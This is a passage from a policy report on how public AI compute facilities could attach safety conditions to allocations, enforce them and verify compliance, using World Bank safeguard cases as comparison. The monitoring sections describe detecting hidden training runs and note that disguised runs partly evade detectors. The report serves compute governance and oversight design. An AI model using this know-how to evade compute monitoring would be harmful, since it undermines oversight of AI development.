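Finding chips elsewhere would not be the main difficulty, since about 114 GPUs running for a year supply a million GPU-hours. xAI said in 2025 that it had about 200,000 GPUs at a single site in Memphis, about 37 times as many as Isambard-AI has. Because private capacity is so much larger, a public facility mostly controls a subsidy and cannot stop a determined customer with money from buying computing time elsewhere.

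Demand for that subsidy is strong, judging by the queue in New York and the lottery in Britain, though neither shows how many hours people wanted for each one available. When the queue is long, a facility need not weaken its terms to keep its machines busy, because if one user refuses the conditions, another will take the hours.

| User | Example award | Cost to replace at $3 per GPU-hour | Likely alternative |
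|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student | 10,000 GPU-hours | $30,000 | A smaller project, or another public machine |
| University team | 1,000,000 GPU-hours | $3 million | A new grant or an industrial partner |
| Start-up with investors | 50,000 GPU-hours | $150,000 | A commercial cloud or its own machines |
| Large company | Varies | It already pays most project costs in the UK | Its own or rented machines |

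A facility therefore has the most leverage over academics with big projects. If safety work took 5% of the award, the university team would spend $150,000 on it, but would lose the whole $3 million award by leaving, so it would almost certainly stay. Even a rich company would not leave just to save $150,000.

A start-up might still go elsewhere because of delays or restrictions on releasing its model. If it spends $200,000 a month on salaries and other bills, a three-month delay costs it $600,000, four times the value of a 50,000-hour award. A ban on release could put it out of business. A facility that wants to keep commercial users should therefore worry more about slow decisions and unclear publication rules than about the price of the tests.

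### What Polish start-ups wanted

*Making Public Compute Work for Applied AI Startups* (2026), by the European policy research group Interface, gives some idea of how companies see the choice. Interface interviewed ten organisations in Poland, including five start-ups and the host of one of the country's two AI Factories. Three of the start-ups worked in healthcare and life sciences, one in space technology and one in defence. None was building a large general-purpose model.

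All five start-ups called the cost of compute an important constraint, so a subsidy would matter to them. But half of the ten organisations worried about bureaucracy. One start-up wanted a decision within four weeks. Another had tried data-centre services and then bought its own machines, mainly because of cost but also to protect its data. It said that up to 95% of its value came from the data it had collected and labelled. A safety review that required this firm to show its training data to an outsider might drive it away even if the computing time were free.

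Interface also asked whether public compute produces work that would not otherwise have happened, which economists call additionality. This matters for leverage because users whose projects would go ahead anyway have an alternative to accepting the conditions. Interface could not answer the question from its interviews because neither Polish facility was running yet. The start-ups were describing what they expected to need, and nobody could compare firms that received computing time with similar firms that did not.

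The host's description suggests that some of the work would have happened anyway. It presents free compute as a substitute for venture capital that lets founders keep their shares and make their cash last longer. A start-up that could have sold shares to buy the same hours is better off with the subsidy but could manage without it. The host also says Polish start-ups struggle to find investors, and those that find none might not be able to build their models without the free hours.

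The host also expects companies to move to a commercial cloud or their own machines once their product has proved successful. This frees up capacity for the next start-up, but a firm would then leave the facility's supervision at about the time its model reached many more users.

The organisations cared about support and data as well as money. Half of the ten valued local staff who could help them, and six said that data was a basic bottleneck. A commercial cloud may be slower to answer a small customer's questions and may have no suitable medical or satellite data. Providing support and data could give a facility some of the leverage that expertise gave the World Bank in China.

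### Adapting an existing model

A user may also be able to avoid the conditions by adapting an existing model instead of training a new one. Many developers publish their models' weights, and adapting one of these models to a new task takes a small fraction of the compute needed to train from scratch.

As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each of the model's weights and each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. Suppose someone adapts a published model with 70 billion weights using one billion tokens of specialised text:

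6 × 70 billion × 1 billion ≈ 4.2 × 10^20 operations

A GPU that performs 10^15 operations a second at 40% efficiency would need about 290 hours for this. At $3 per hour, the run would cost less than $900. It would use about 0.03% of the compute in the million-hour award, and an entry-level British allocation could cover it more than 30 times. Refusing somebody a million GPU-hours would hardly hinder a project of this kind, and a facility that exempted small allocations would not review it.

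This route is open only where a suitable model already exists. The Polish host told Interface that ambitious start-ups in health and space train their own models because they can't find the specialised ones they need. The plastic-enzyme team might be in the same position. But each published specialised model makes the next project in that field cheaper, which reduces what a facility can demand. Limiting the release of the most dangerous weights would therefore also protect the facility's ability to set conditions later.

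### Who would leave

The users who leave would probably differ from those who stay. A careful team may already plan to filter its data and test its model, so the conditions would add little work. A team that expects to fail the tests, or refuses to consider holding back its weights, has much more to gain by going elsewhere. Strict terms could therefore drive away the risky users and keep the careful ones.

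Suppose 100 teams apply, and ten have projects that a good safety test would stop or change. Six of the ten can afford a commercial cloud and leave. The share of risky projects at the facility falls from 10% to about 4%, but this overstates the gain in safety because the six projects continue elsewhere with no public supervision. The gain comes from the four that stayed and had to change.

That gain may still be worth having. The public no longer pays for the six, and some of them will be smaller or delayed because their owners have to find other funding. Fewer than six might leave, since nobody has measured how users of public compute respond to safety conditions. The lending record shows that borrowers with money sometimes leave, but it can't be used to estimate how many compute users would. The evaluators also did not check whether the projects that left were more harmful than those that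 stayed.

Badly designed conditions could also drive out careful users. A small, careful start-up without a compliance officer may give up on a form that a large, reckless one would hand to its lawyers. Blunt bans can also exclude careful users. EuroHPC's 2024 call required a promise not to use results for military purposes, so the Polish defence start-up would probably have had to stay out, however well it tested its models.

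Short forms and quick decisions would help keep the careful users. A certificate for models that pass might also help, if hospitals or investors came to trust it as some lenders trust the World Bank's approval. These measures would not stop a company with a dangerous project and $3 million to spend from going to a commercial cloud, so only rules that also covered those clouds could reach it.

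## Would a facility enforce its own conditions?

Suppose the plastic-enzyme team accepts its commitment plan, uses its first 100,000 GPU-hours and then skips a test. The facility can withhold the next instalment, but someone on its staff has to decide to. Development banks have long had this kind of power and seldom used it. Clark wrote that the World Bank's ability to use its leverage in human rights cases was "more frequently denied than exercised". Yet that leverage could work quickly. In 2001 Chad's government arrested and beat an opposition candidate who had also represented villagers in a complaint about the oil pipeline. The government released him immediately after the Bank's president, James Wolfensohn, telephoned Chad's president.

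### Why lenders let breaches pass

Bank staff have had little to gain from enforcing a safeguard. *Caught in the Middle* (Buntaine, 2011) reports that after the Wapenhans report criticized the World Bank's approval culture, the Asian, African and Inter-American development banks reviewed their own projects and found the same culture. The Asian bank's task force traced it to the bank's duty to transfer a planned sum to its borrowers every year. An official who stops a payment makes that target harder to reach.

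The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group heard similar complaints in 2010. "Nobody wants to work on safeguards," one country director said. A manager added that promotions favoured staff who ran their own projects over those who helped with safeguards on other people's. The Bank set money aside for safeguard specialists while a project was being prepared, but not for supervising it afterwards. Some 76% of managers were satisfied with environmental safeguards during preparation and 52% during supervision. For social safeguards, the figures were 65% and 41%. The evaluators also sampled 28 IFC projects more than two years old and found that nobody had monitored the client's action plan in six.

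Enforcement can also hurt the people a project is meant to help. If a bank stops paying for a rural road, the villagers wait longer for a way to reach the hospital, while the officials who broke the agreement may lose nothing. Economists call a version of this problem the Samaritan's dilemma. A lender that wants to help poor people would rather pay than withhold the money, whatever their government does, and the government knows it. Banks may also keep lending despite a breach so that the borrower can repay its earlier loans.

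A lender may also fail to enforce its conditions because the borrower has powerful allies. The economist Ravi Kanbur pointed to Zaire and Senegal, which repeatedly broke the conditions of their World Bank loans in the 1980s and early 1990s but kept receiving instalments. Kanbur could see no explanation except pressure from the United States and France.

### Conditions for friends and for others

In *The political economy of conditionality* (2021, a version of a 2009 article), Kilby looked for this favouritism in 97 countries between 1984 and 2005. All had structural adjustment loans, so the study concerns policy conditions, not safeguards.

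Kilby could not see the conditions of each loan or how much the Bank had paid out on it, so Kilby used two signs of whether a government was keeping its promises: inflation, which often rises when a government overspends, and whether the country had devalued its currency, a common condition of these loans. Kilby compared these signs with the World Bank's total payments to the country that year, allowing for how much the Bank had promised and for lasting differences between countries. A country counted as a friend of the United States if, in the previous year, it had sided with Washington more on the UN votes that the State Department called important than on UN votes in general.

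Countries that were not friends received about $16 million less from the Bank when their inflation was 20 percentage points higher, against a typical $119 million a year. They also received less when they failed to devalue. Among friends, Kilby found no reliable link between the Bank's payments and either inflation or failure to devalue. The pattern held in both halves of the period. It was absent when countries had no adjustment loans, so it probably has something to do with the conditions.

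The evidence is still indirect. America's friends made up 87% of the observations, which leaves few other countries for comparison, and their loans may have had looser conditions from the start, though Kilby doubts this explains the whole difference. *Do Domestic Politics Shape US Influence in the World Bank* traces the favouritism to years when the president faced a Congress that the other party at least partly controlled. Perhaps presidents who could not get aid for an ally through Congress turned to the Bank instead. The pattern is not universal, since loans from the Inter-American Development Bank did not consistently reach America's friends faster.

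A broken safeguard might be harder to overlook than a missed inflation target, because the people harmed can protest. But the study is good reason to expect uneven enforcement when a large shareholder cares who the borrower is.

### Whether a bad record costs a borrower later loans

A bank that will not stop a payment can still refuse the next loan. Buntaine tested whether banks do this, using evidence on safeguards specifically. Research assistants read evaluations of finished projects and scored how well environmental safeguards had worked in practice, from 1 to 4. About half of the evaluations that covered the subject described serious problems or breaches. Buntaine then tested whether a country's record over five years predicted its chances of getting another environmentally risky project, allowing for the quality of its government and the number of projects it received.

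At the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank, countries with more good results were somewhat more likely to get another risky project. Countries with more bad results were less likely to get one, but this link was statistically weak at the World Bank, and at the Asian Development Bank it appeared only when Buntaine excluded failures that involved a badly designed project. Once a bank had approved a risky project, the country's record had no visible effect on how much money it got.

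The African Development Bank, by contrast, approved more risky projects for countries with poor records. Buntaine suspects that the bank's safeguard system was too weak to discourage anyone. It had assigned an environmental risk class to only 869 of the 1,746 projects the bank approved between 2000 and 2009.

Buntaine also interviewed 54 people at the banks, who explained why a bad record mattered. No procedure required staff to act on an evaluation. They avoided countries with poor records mostly because risky projects there took longer to get approved, and slow approvals hurt their careers. The desire for quick approval could also work against safeguards. Staff at the Asian bank described calling a new expressway the "rehabilitation" of an existing road to avoid a full assessment. Both banks also approved more risky projects in countries with fewer civil liberties, where opponents were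 presumably less able to delay them.

*Giving aid effectively* (Buntaine, 2016), a later book, is more hopeful. It argues that member countries have made the banks more effective by producing better information about performance. A compute facility could use the same self-interest. If it keeps a record of a team's broken promises, and every new application from that team means extra work for reviewers, they will have their own reasons to prefer other applicants.

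### The road in Uganda

The World Bank does sometimes stop a project. In 2011 it agreed to lend Uganda $75 million to rebuild 66 kilometres of road between Kamwenge and Fort Portal, on top of an earlier $190 million for transport. Its staff planned for resettling about 2,200 people but not for more than 400 construction workers arriving in a poor rural area. An early assessment had put the road in the highest risk class, but someone then moved it down a class, and the files contain no explanation for the change.

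The World Bank's *Lessons Learned and Agenda for Action* (2016) gives an unusually frank account of what followed. The contractor started work in August 2013 without an approved plan for managing environmental and social risks at the site. In June 2014 a Bank inspection led to a halt in earthworks and quarrying, partly because construction had begun before everyone along the route had received compensation. Work resumed in stages, stopped again in September and restarted in November. The Bank had not suspended its payments, and it then raised the project's safeguard rating by two notches, which its reviewers later judged premature.

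On December 17, 2014, the Bank received a letter from residents of Bigodi, a community on the road, who alleged that road workers were sexually abusing girls. The Bank's missions in January and February, made up largely of people already supervising the project, found nothing to confirm the allegation. The Bank also hesitated to work with Joy for Children Uganda, a local group that knew the residents, because the group was campaigning at the time over the rewrite of the Bank's safeguards. When the Bank and the group visited together in May, they confirmed two cases of child sexual abuse.

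In August another mission reported that the workers' behaviour had improved. Three weeks later, residents sent a second complaint to the Inspection Panel. The Bank suspended payments on October 22, 2015, ten months after the first letter, and cancelled the project on December 21. When the Bank announced the cancellation, its president, Jim Yong Kim, blamed the Bank's own supervision as well as the government and the contractor (World Bank, 2015). Kim later called it "highly unusual" to cancel before the Panel had finished investigating (World Bank, 2016).

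Some of the delay came from ordinary disorganisation. A single manager was responsible for transport projects across all of Africa, and the country office had only an acting head from January to May. But the reviewers, writing 24 years after the Wapenhans report, also found that the Bank had known from the start how weak Uganda's roads authority was, and that plans to strengthen it had taken second place to "competing pressures to lend".

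The Bank stayed involved with the victims after the cancellation. Its board approved an action plan in November 2016, according to the World Bank (2016). According to the Bank Information Center's *Children’s rights at the World Bank*, the Bank set up an emergency child protection programme, run by the large development organisation BRAC, and later paid BRAC, Joy for Children and others to work on preventing abuse along the road. The Accountability Research Center (2018) reports that affected people received support services and that the government purged a corrupt agency. A further $40 million project against gender-based violence won approval in June 2017, but the Bank later cancelled that too, according to the Bank Information Center's *Why did the World Bank just cancel its Uganda Gender-Based Violence Prevention*.

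After cancelling the road, the Bank still had some leverage in Uganda because it had other projects there. A week later it suspended construction on two of them, and the following month its directors agreed with the government on what the roads authority had to do before the Bank would reassess it. Threatening the road alone had achieved less, since two weeks before the cancellation, with payments already suspended, the authority was still refusing to end the contractor's contract. A facility might have similar leverage over a university whose researchers hold a dozen allocations, though it would be harsh to stop eleven projects because of one.

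### The park in Tanzania

The Bank was no faster in Tanzania. In 2017 it approved REGROW, a $150 million project to develop tourism in the south of the country, including Ruaha National Park. In April 2023 the Oakland Institute, a Californian research and campaign group, warned the Bank that park rangers were killing villagers and seizing their cattle, and that the government planned to evict people to enlarge the park. Villagers complained to the Inspection Panel in June.

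The Bank suspended payments in April 2024, a year after the warning. By then it had paid out at least $100 million, so the suspension withheld at most a third of the money. The project ended in November 2024 at the government's request. In April 2025 the Bank published the Panel's critical findings and an action plan to support livelihoods around the park. The Oakland Institute said the plan fell far short of what the victims were owed.

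In both countries the Bank's own staff supervised the project, but outsiders still had to tell it about the worst abuse. Each time, the Bank took most of a year to stop paying, which is slow even for a road project. The entry-level British allocation of GPU-hours lasts three months, so a facility that reacted at the same speed would suspend the user about seven months after the allocation ran out.

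### The schools in Kenya

The IFC had already ended its investment in Bridge International Academies when the time came to repair the harm. Bridge runs low-cost private schools, many of them in Kenya. From 2014 the IFC bought about $13.5 million of shares in Bridge's parent company. An investor that buys shares has no later instalments to withhold, but it has some say over the company while it holds them.

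Staff from the IFC's complaints body heard allegations of child sexual abuse at Bridge schools when they visited Kenya in February 2020, and the body opened its own inquiry. The IFC sold its shares in March 2022, while the inquiry was still open. In March 2024, the World Bank Group's board approved an action plan under which the IFC would itself fund support for survivors. The Group's president, Ajay Banga, apologised for the children's trauma. Campaigners wanted direct compensation as well. Critics had also accused the IFC of trying to cover up the abuse, and the law firm Freshfields carried out an outside review of the case in 2025.

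The IFC gave up its best means of making the company contribute or change its schools when it sold its stake. It could still spend its own money, and to its credit it agreed to do so. Its general approach to remedial action, adopted in 2025, makes the client mainly responsible for repairing harm and gives the IFC a supporting role. This is reasonable while the IFC is still an investor, because it can press the client to pay. After a sale, the client can decline. An investor who wants a say over remedy therefore has to secure that before selling, for example by making the company set money aside or promise in the sale contract to keep cooperating with an inquiry.

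### After the weights have left

A compute facility could lose its hold much faster than the IFC did. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, the time needed to copy it is:

140 gigabytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10 gigabits per second = 112 seconds

Once the team has a copy of the model elsewhere, the facility can't stop the team from using it by closing its accounts. Closing them still punishes the team and may deter the next one. If the team has published the weights, even the team can't take them back.

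The facility has one advantage over a bank, because a model trained on its machines has to leave through its network. Staff could therefore require approval before a high-risk model's weights leave, which would be much easier than chasing copies afterwards. The requirement would be a nuisance to researchers, who routinely move large files in and out, so it makes sense only for the few projects that staff have put in the highest risk class.

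### What a facility gets credit for

Public compute facilities have their own approval culture to worry about. They report how many projects they support and how much of the machine is in use, and stopping a project over a failed test would improve neither figure.

Pressure to keep the machine busy might work differently from pressure to lend. A bank can lend unspent money later, but a facility cannot recover an idle GPU-hour, so its staff have a reason not to pause a project when no other team is ready to use the time. A queue of other teams would remove most of this pressure, since they would have little time to fill. The plastic-enzyme team's last instalment amounts to less than four days of Isambard-AI's full capacity.

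The facility's desire for successful projects is a bigger problem. It wants papers in good journals and start-ups it can show to ministers, and the team with the most impressive model may be the one it needs to stop. Its ties to users and their backers could also discourage enforcement. At Empire AI, the member universities govern the facility and also employ its users. In Europe, national governments decide who gets half the time on shared machines, and they may be unhappy if the host suspends a company they have been promoting. Kilby's results suggest that a host would be more patient with such a company than with one that has no patron.

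Several changes would make enforcement easier for staff. The first is to withhold computing hours by default. In Uganda, the Bank kept paying until someone senior decided to stop. A facility could instead program its accounting system to hold the next instalment of hours until a named person confirms the test result. That person might still sign without reading the result, but there would be a record of who signed.

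The person who signs off on a project's safety conditions should not be the one who gets credit for the project. A World Bank country director suggested paying for safeguard specialists from a central budget, as the Bank already did for purchasing and financial management specialists, so that project managers would not have to find the money. A facility could fund one or two safety officers the same way. It could also publish how many tests were due each year, how many teams missed them and what happened next. Funders who saw those figures next to the number of projects might start asking about them.

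### Penalties that facilities have used

Most of the written penalties are forms of exclusion. Under the ACCESS policy, a user who violates the rules can lose access to both the central services and the machines of the universities that supply computing time. Project leaders, suppliers and the organisations that grant access can all suspend or end it. Illegal activity will also be reported for prosecution under the policy.

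The best-known case of enforcement concerns money rather than safety. In March 2014 the NSF's inspector general reported that a researcher had used NSF-funded supercomputers at two universities to mine bitcoin, a digital currency earned by running calculations. The mining used more than $150,000 worth of computing time and produced bitcoin worth $8,000 to $10,000. The researcher claimed to be testing the computers, but neither university had authorised any tests. The universities cut off the researcher's access, and the NSF had the researcher suspended from awards across the federal government. That year Harvard also permanently banned someone from its research computers for mining dogecoin, another digital currency.

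So institutions that run large computers will punish a user, and the penalty can reach well beyond one machine. But the bitcoin case is weak evidence of how a facility would handle a safety breach, because these decisions were easy. Mining was plainly outside the approved project, nobody important wanted it to continue, and stopping it did no harm to science. A safety breach will usually be less clear. A team may have run its test three weeks late, used a weaker version of it, or failed by a margin that two experts would interpret differently. The team may also be doing excellent work.

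### Choosing a penalty that staff will impose

A severe penalty deters nobody if staff can't bring themselves to use it. Suppose the plastic-enzyme team could save $150,000 by skipping its safety work, and that losing the whole allocation would cost it $3 million. If staff end the allocation for only one in 40 teams that skip the work, the average cost of skipping is:

$3,000,000 ÷ 40 = $75,000

A team that cared only about money would skip the work. Now suppose that staff instead take away 100,000 GPU-hours, worth $300,000, and do so in two cases out of three:

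$300,000 × 2/3 = $200,000

On average, the same team would now lose more from the milder penalty than from doing the safety work, so it would do the work. The probabilities are invented, and most researchers have better motives than this. Still, the World Bank's contracts had allowed suspension and cancellation for decades, and borrowers learned that the Bank rarely used either.

| Penalty | When it has force | Could it stop a dangerous release? | Main weakness |
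|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the whole allocation | While the team still needs hours | Only if the weights have not left | Staff hesitate because it destroys good work too |
| Withholding an instalment | Until the last instalment | It may delay one, but the team could finish training elsewhere | No force once the team has all its hours |
| Holding the weights | Until the facility hands them over | Yes, if nobody has another copy | Firms may refuse, and thieves have a target |
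| Barring future allocations | As long as the team wants to come back | No | Little effect on a company that needs the facility once |

Instalments are the most practical of these for ordinary breaches. They let staff respond in proportion, and a team that fixes the problem can carry on. Staff lose this leverage once a team has received all its hours, so the largest instalment should come last, as in the plastic-enzyme example. When Chad repaid its pipeline loan out of oil money, the lender could do little because Chad already had what it wanted.

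Holding the weights as a deposit covers the period after that. The team trains its model on the facility's machines, and the weights stay there until the model has passed its final test. If the team leaves a copy but also keeps one, the facility can test the model later, which is useful for an investigation, but the team can still publish the model. To prevent a release, the facility has to hold the only copy of the weights, including any versions saved during training that the team could otherwise finish training elsewhere.

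A deposit is a lot to ask of users. A start-up may have put most of its money into those weights, and would want to know who can open the file, who pays if somebody steals it and how soon a decision will come. The facility would need much better security than most university computing centres have. It might be wiser to leave deposits to a few well-guarded sites and accept that some companies will refuse to make them.

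Barring people from future allocations is a penalty well suited to academics, who apply for computing time throughout their careers. EuroHPC JU already claimed this power in 2024 over teams that failed to submit a final report, so extending it to a missed safety test would be a small step. Facilities would have to share their records, because a ban from one machine has little effect on a researcher who can apply to another. They would also have to decide whether to ban everyone on a team, as EuroHPC JU's rule did, since a doctoral student could then lose years of work because a professor ignored a test. A facility could avoid this by barring only the project leader, who signed the commitment plan, and letting the student apply again under someone else.

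## Could a facility tell whether users comply?

Withholding GPU-hours works only if somebody notices that a team has broken its promises. World Bank staff could visit a project and demand reports for years, yet they often did not know what had happened to the people they were supposed to protect.

### What the World Bank could not see

On March 4, 2015, the World Bank released three internal reports covering two decades of resettlement. In a press release (World Bank 2015), the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, admitted that the Bank had supervised the work poorly and lacked strong systems for tracking whether anyone followed its policies.

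The World Bank's *Involuntary Resettlement Portfolio Review* (2014) covered 59 projects that the Bank approved between July 2004 and June 2009. Resettlement specialists at the Bank read each project's files and asked its staff for more information where needed. They then rated how well the borrower had paid compensation, rehoused people and restored their incomes, with "don't know" as one of the possible ratings.

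In 27 of the 44 projects where the question applied, the reviewers could not tell how families had fared after moving, and in 24 of 43 they could not tell whether people had recovered their incomes. Most of the projects they could judge had done reasonably well, but borrowers with good results have more reason to record them. The sample also included only projects with a resettlement plan, so record-keeping elsewhere was probably worse.

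Only 10 projects had any borrower reports on resettlement in their files, and four of those had just one. The specialists could not tell whether the other borrowers had failed to monitor, had written no reports, or had sent reports that the Bank lost. They rated the Bank's own supervision as at least moderately satisfactory in 51 projects, but mostly because social specialists had attended the visits.

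Human Rights Watch (2015) pointed out that the Bank had finished one review in May 2012 and another in June 2014. The Bank published both reviews five days after the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) and the Huffington Post told the Bank they had found gaps in its protection of displaced people, according to ICIJ's *Former World Bank Officials Raise Doubts About Reform Plan* (2015).

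The journalists had spent 11 months trying to count those people, and estimated that projects approved between 2004 and 2013 had displaced 3,350,449 people. ICIJ's *From Thousands of World Bank Documents, a Unique New Database* explains that most of the numbers came from resettlement plans, which borrowers normally write before anyone moves. The total is therefore closer to a forecast than a count. It includes both people who lost their homes and people who lost less than 1% of their land. ICIJ did not claim that all of them had gone without fair compensation.

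The total could also be too low. ICIJ's *124 Countries, 969 Projects, 3.4m Displaced* lists 969 projects with confirmed or possible displacement, of which only 422 were confirmed. Many projects had only a framework, a document that sets out principles for resettlement before anyone knows who will have to move. The Bank's reviewers looked at 172 projects with frameworks and found a full plan on file for 31. An internal audit had figures for only 204 of the 747 resettlement projects active in 2009, according to River Resource Hub's *Dammed, Displaced and Forgotten*.

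### Why banks rely on borrowers' reports

A borrower has people on site every day, while World Bank staff visit for a few weeks a year. The Bank therefore has to rely on reports from the officials whose work it is checking. Its Independent Evaluation Group accepted that borrowers may take more responsibility when they do their own monitoring, but wanted them to publish their findings and have a third party verify them.

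Visits caught some false reports. On a road project in East Asia, the borrower's resettlement staff said they did not need to acquire any land, but visitors found that the local authority had already cleared strips of land along the route. The results depended heavily on who made the visit. On another project, no safeguard specialist joined any visit for almost two years, and a later team concluded that a specialist would have caught many of the problems early.

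Outside monitors also helped. On a highway project in Azerbaijan, an international consultant visited three times in three months, talked to affected people and checked how the project was acquiring land. The project office welcomed the visits because the consultant also helped with its paperwork. But several borrowers were slow to hire monitors, and one urban project in East Asia took about three years to do so.

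A final report from the plastic-enzyme team would have the same weakness as a borrower's report. But a computing facility has a big advantage over a bank because its machines automatically record much of what users do.

### What a facility can observe

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what companies that rent out computers can learn about their customers. These companies already collect a lot of information for billing and maintenance.

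Computing providers know who their customers are, or at least who those customers claim to be. A public facility could use its identity checks to enforce a ban on a project leader who skipped a safety test. But checks at sign-up do not prevent someone from later lending an account to a colleague.

They also know from their own records, which customers can hardly falsify, how many chips each customer uses and for how long. These records show the most training a customer could have done. Even if its chips never had to wait for data, the enzyme team's allocation could supply no more than 3.6 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the usual threshold for the AI Act's strictest duties. The facility can therefore be confident that this allocation alone did not take a model past the threshold, without looking at the team's work. But the team might have started training on another machine. Heim and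 colleagues recommend recording the rate of computing as well as the total, since somebody who splits a large run between several providers may still stand out by using an unusual number of chips at once.

Network traffic inside the machine shows which chips are working together. Outbound traffic shows how much data is leaving, which matters if the weights of a high-risk model are supposed to stay at the facility. A transfer of 140 gigabytes is easy to notice, but it could be a model or an ordinary set of microscope images.

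| What the facility sees | Safety condition it could verify | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Only approved people use the machine | Users can share accounts |
| GPU-hours and number of chips | The project stays below a compute limit | No record of work on other machines |
| Network traffic | High-risk weights stay at the facility | The size of a transfer does not reveal its contents |
| Power use and chip activity | The user runs the approved kind of job | No information about what a model learns |
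| Code and data, with consent | The training data contains no human viruses | Exposes confidential work |
| Saved versions of the model, with consent | The team trained the model as it said, and the model passes its tests | Needs experts and extra computing time |

Providers do not normally look at the last two. Heim and colleagues found that a provider without direct access to a customer's code and data could not tell what kind of data the customer had used or whether a particular safety test had taken place. Most of the conditions in the enzyme team's commitment plan also can't be checked without that access.

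### Telling training from other work

Power use and chip activity can show whether a job is training a model or running a finished one (inference). In training, the computer also calculates how to adjust the model after each batch of data. This roughly triples the computation for the same amount of data and leaves a pattern in the chips' activity.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, such as temperature, power and memory use. They took the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU, and used them to build a program that recognises training. It classified 98.2% of cases correctly and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training. They then disguised training runs and improved the program after each round. The disguises that were hardest to detect came from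 someone who had studied how the program worked. When these disguises were new to the program, it detected 43% to 87% of them.

Even a 3% error rate creates work for staff. Suppose a facility runs 1,000 jobs that are not supposed to involve training, and 20 of them do. The program would catch nearly all 20, but it would also flag about 30 jobs that involved no training, so most of the users questioned by staff would have done nothing wrong. This is tolerable if the facility's first step is to send a polite email, but not if it is to suspend the user's account.

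Rahman and Tajdari's method works only if nobody has tampered with the readings. Tampering is a serious problem when a regulator wants to check chips that a company owns. It is much less of a problem at a public facility, which owns the chips and can collect the readings itself. Countries that share a pool might still distrust the country that hosts the machine, and they could then use sensors outside the chips.

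In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around a GPU's power cables and used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They tested only one GPU, and a large facility would need many probes to cover every chip.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect training with only one power meter for a whole building. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. In five-minute samples, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training and wrongly flagged 1% of samples without training. Over a full day, it still detected training 87% of the time under the most effective disguise the researchers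 found. In a small experiment, that disguise nearly doubled the compute needed for the same result.

The power data behind these figures came from a simulation in which one job took 90% of the peak computing power. On a shared supercomputer with hundreds of jobs, the rhythm of any one job would probably be harder to pick out. Other repetitive work can also set off the detector.

The bigger limitation for a public facility is that many of its users have permission to train models. The enzyme team's power use would look much the same whether or not its data contained human viruses. Recognising training is more useful when the allocation was for something else, such as running existing models. Power data could also expose a user who mines cryptocurrency on an allocation meant for training, since Rahman and Tajdari included mining in their experiments.

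Even this use may not last. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may become an unreliable boundary for rules, since developers can increasingly improve results by adapting existing models or by using more compute when a model answers.

### Checking claims about code and data

The facility needs the team's cooperation to check what a model is learning. For the enzyme team's model, the easiest check is to search the training data for the genomes of human viruses before training starts. The facility can then take a digital fingerprint of the approved file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and use it to confirm that the training job uses the same file.

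*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a small working system of this type. A user submits a model, a dataset and settings, and the platform runs the training itself. It then signs a record of the inputs and outputs, so others can later check that nobody has changed the files. The prototype handles only simple tasks with tables and images. The signature proves only which file the machine used, so someone still has to examine the file.

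A facility can go further by repeating parts of the training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses a version of this problem in which one side wants proof of the other's claim that certain code and data produced a model. *OVIG* (2026) proposes a procedure for customers who pay someone else to train a model. The trainer saves the model at regular intervals and locks the record before a random draw decides which stretches of training to check. A committee then repeats those stretches from the saved versions and sees whether it gets nearly the same result. At a public facility, the staff would act as the committee and the team as the trainer.

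Suppose the enzyme team's training consists of 1,000 equal stretches, and the team secretly used forbidden data in 5% of them. If the facility repeats 20 stretches chosen at random, and a repeat always exposes the forbidden data, the chance of catching the team is:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

Repeating 60 stretches raises this to about 95%. But if the training used the whole allocation, 60 stretches would take 60,000 GPU-hours, worth $180,000 at $3 per hour, which is more than the estimated $150,000 cost of all the project's safety work. Checking fingerprints costs very little by comparison, so it makes sense to check them routinely and repeat training only when something looks wrong.

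*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expresses optimism that repeating parts of a training run can verify practically every property of it. But the checkers need the full training record, including code and data, as well as a data centre that both sides trust. A public facility might already be such a data centre.

In future, users may be able to prove some facts about their work without showing it to anyone. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how confidential computing, which runs programs in a protected part of a chip, could allow this. A start-up might prove that its data had passed a virus search without revealing the data. But *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls it an open problem to verify, while protecting privacy, that a developer trained a model to follow particular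 principles. A facility writing its rules now should assume that someone will have to look at the data.

### Judging whether a model is dangerous

Even a perfect record of the training would not show what the model can do. The only way to find out is to test the model. A team could honestly follow its plan, leave out every human virus, and still end up with a model that has learned enough from related viruses to be dangerous.

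The facility should run the most important tests itself, or ask an independent expert to, using a saved version of the model taken from the facility's own disks. Otherwise a team could submit an earlier, weaker version. Testers may not know how to bring out all of a model's abilities, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure.

Few computing centres employ anyone who can judge whether a protein model's predictions about a virus are worrying. The Bank had a similar problem on its resettlement visits, where inspectors lacked the right expertise. Only a few projects need their models tested for such risks, so several facilities could share the same specialists. Britain could also ask its AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) to test models from Isambard-AI.

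### What Microsoft learned from journalists

In August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company had said in May that a review found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken them.

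After the Guardian's report, Microsoft ordered a second review. On September 25 its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. Smith said the reviewers had not opened the customer's files but had used Microsoft's own business records, which supported parts of the story, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. He said the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not get, partly because of its privacy promises to customers.

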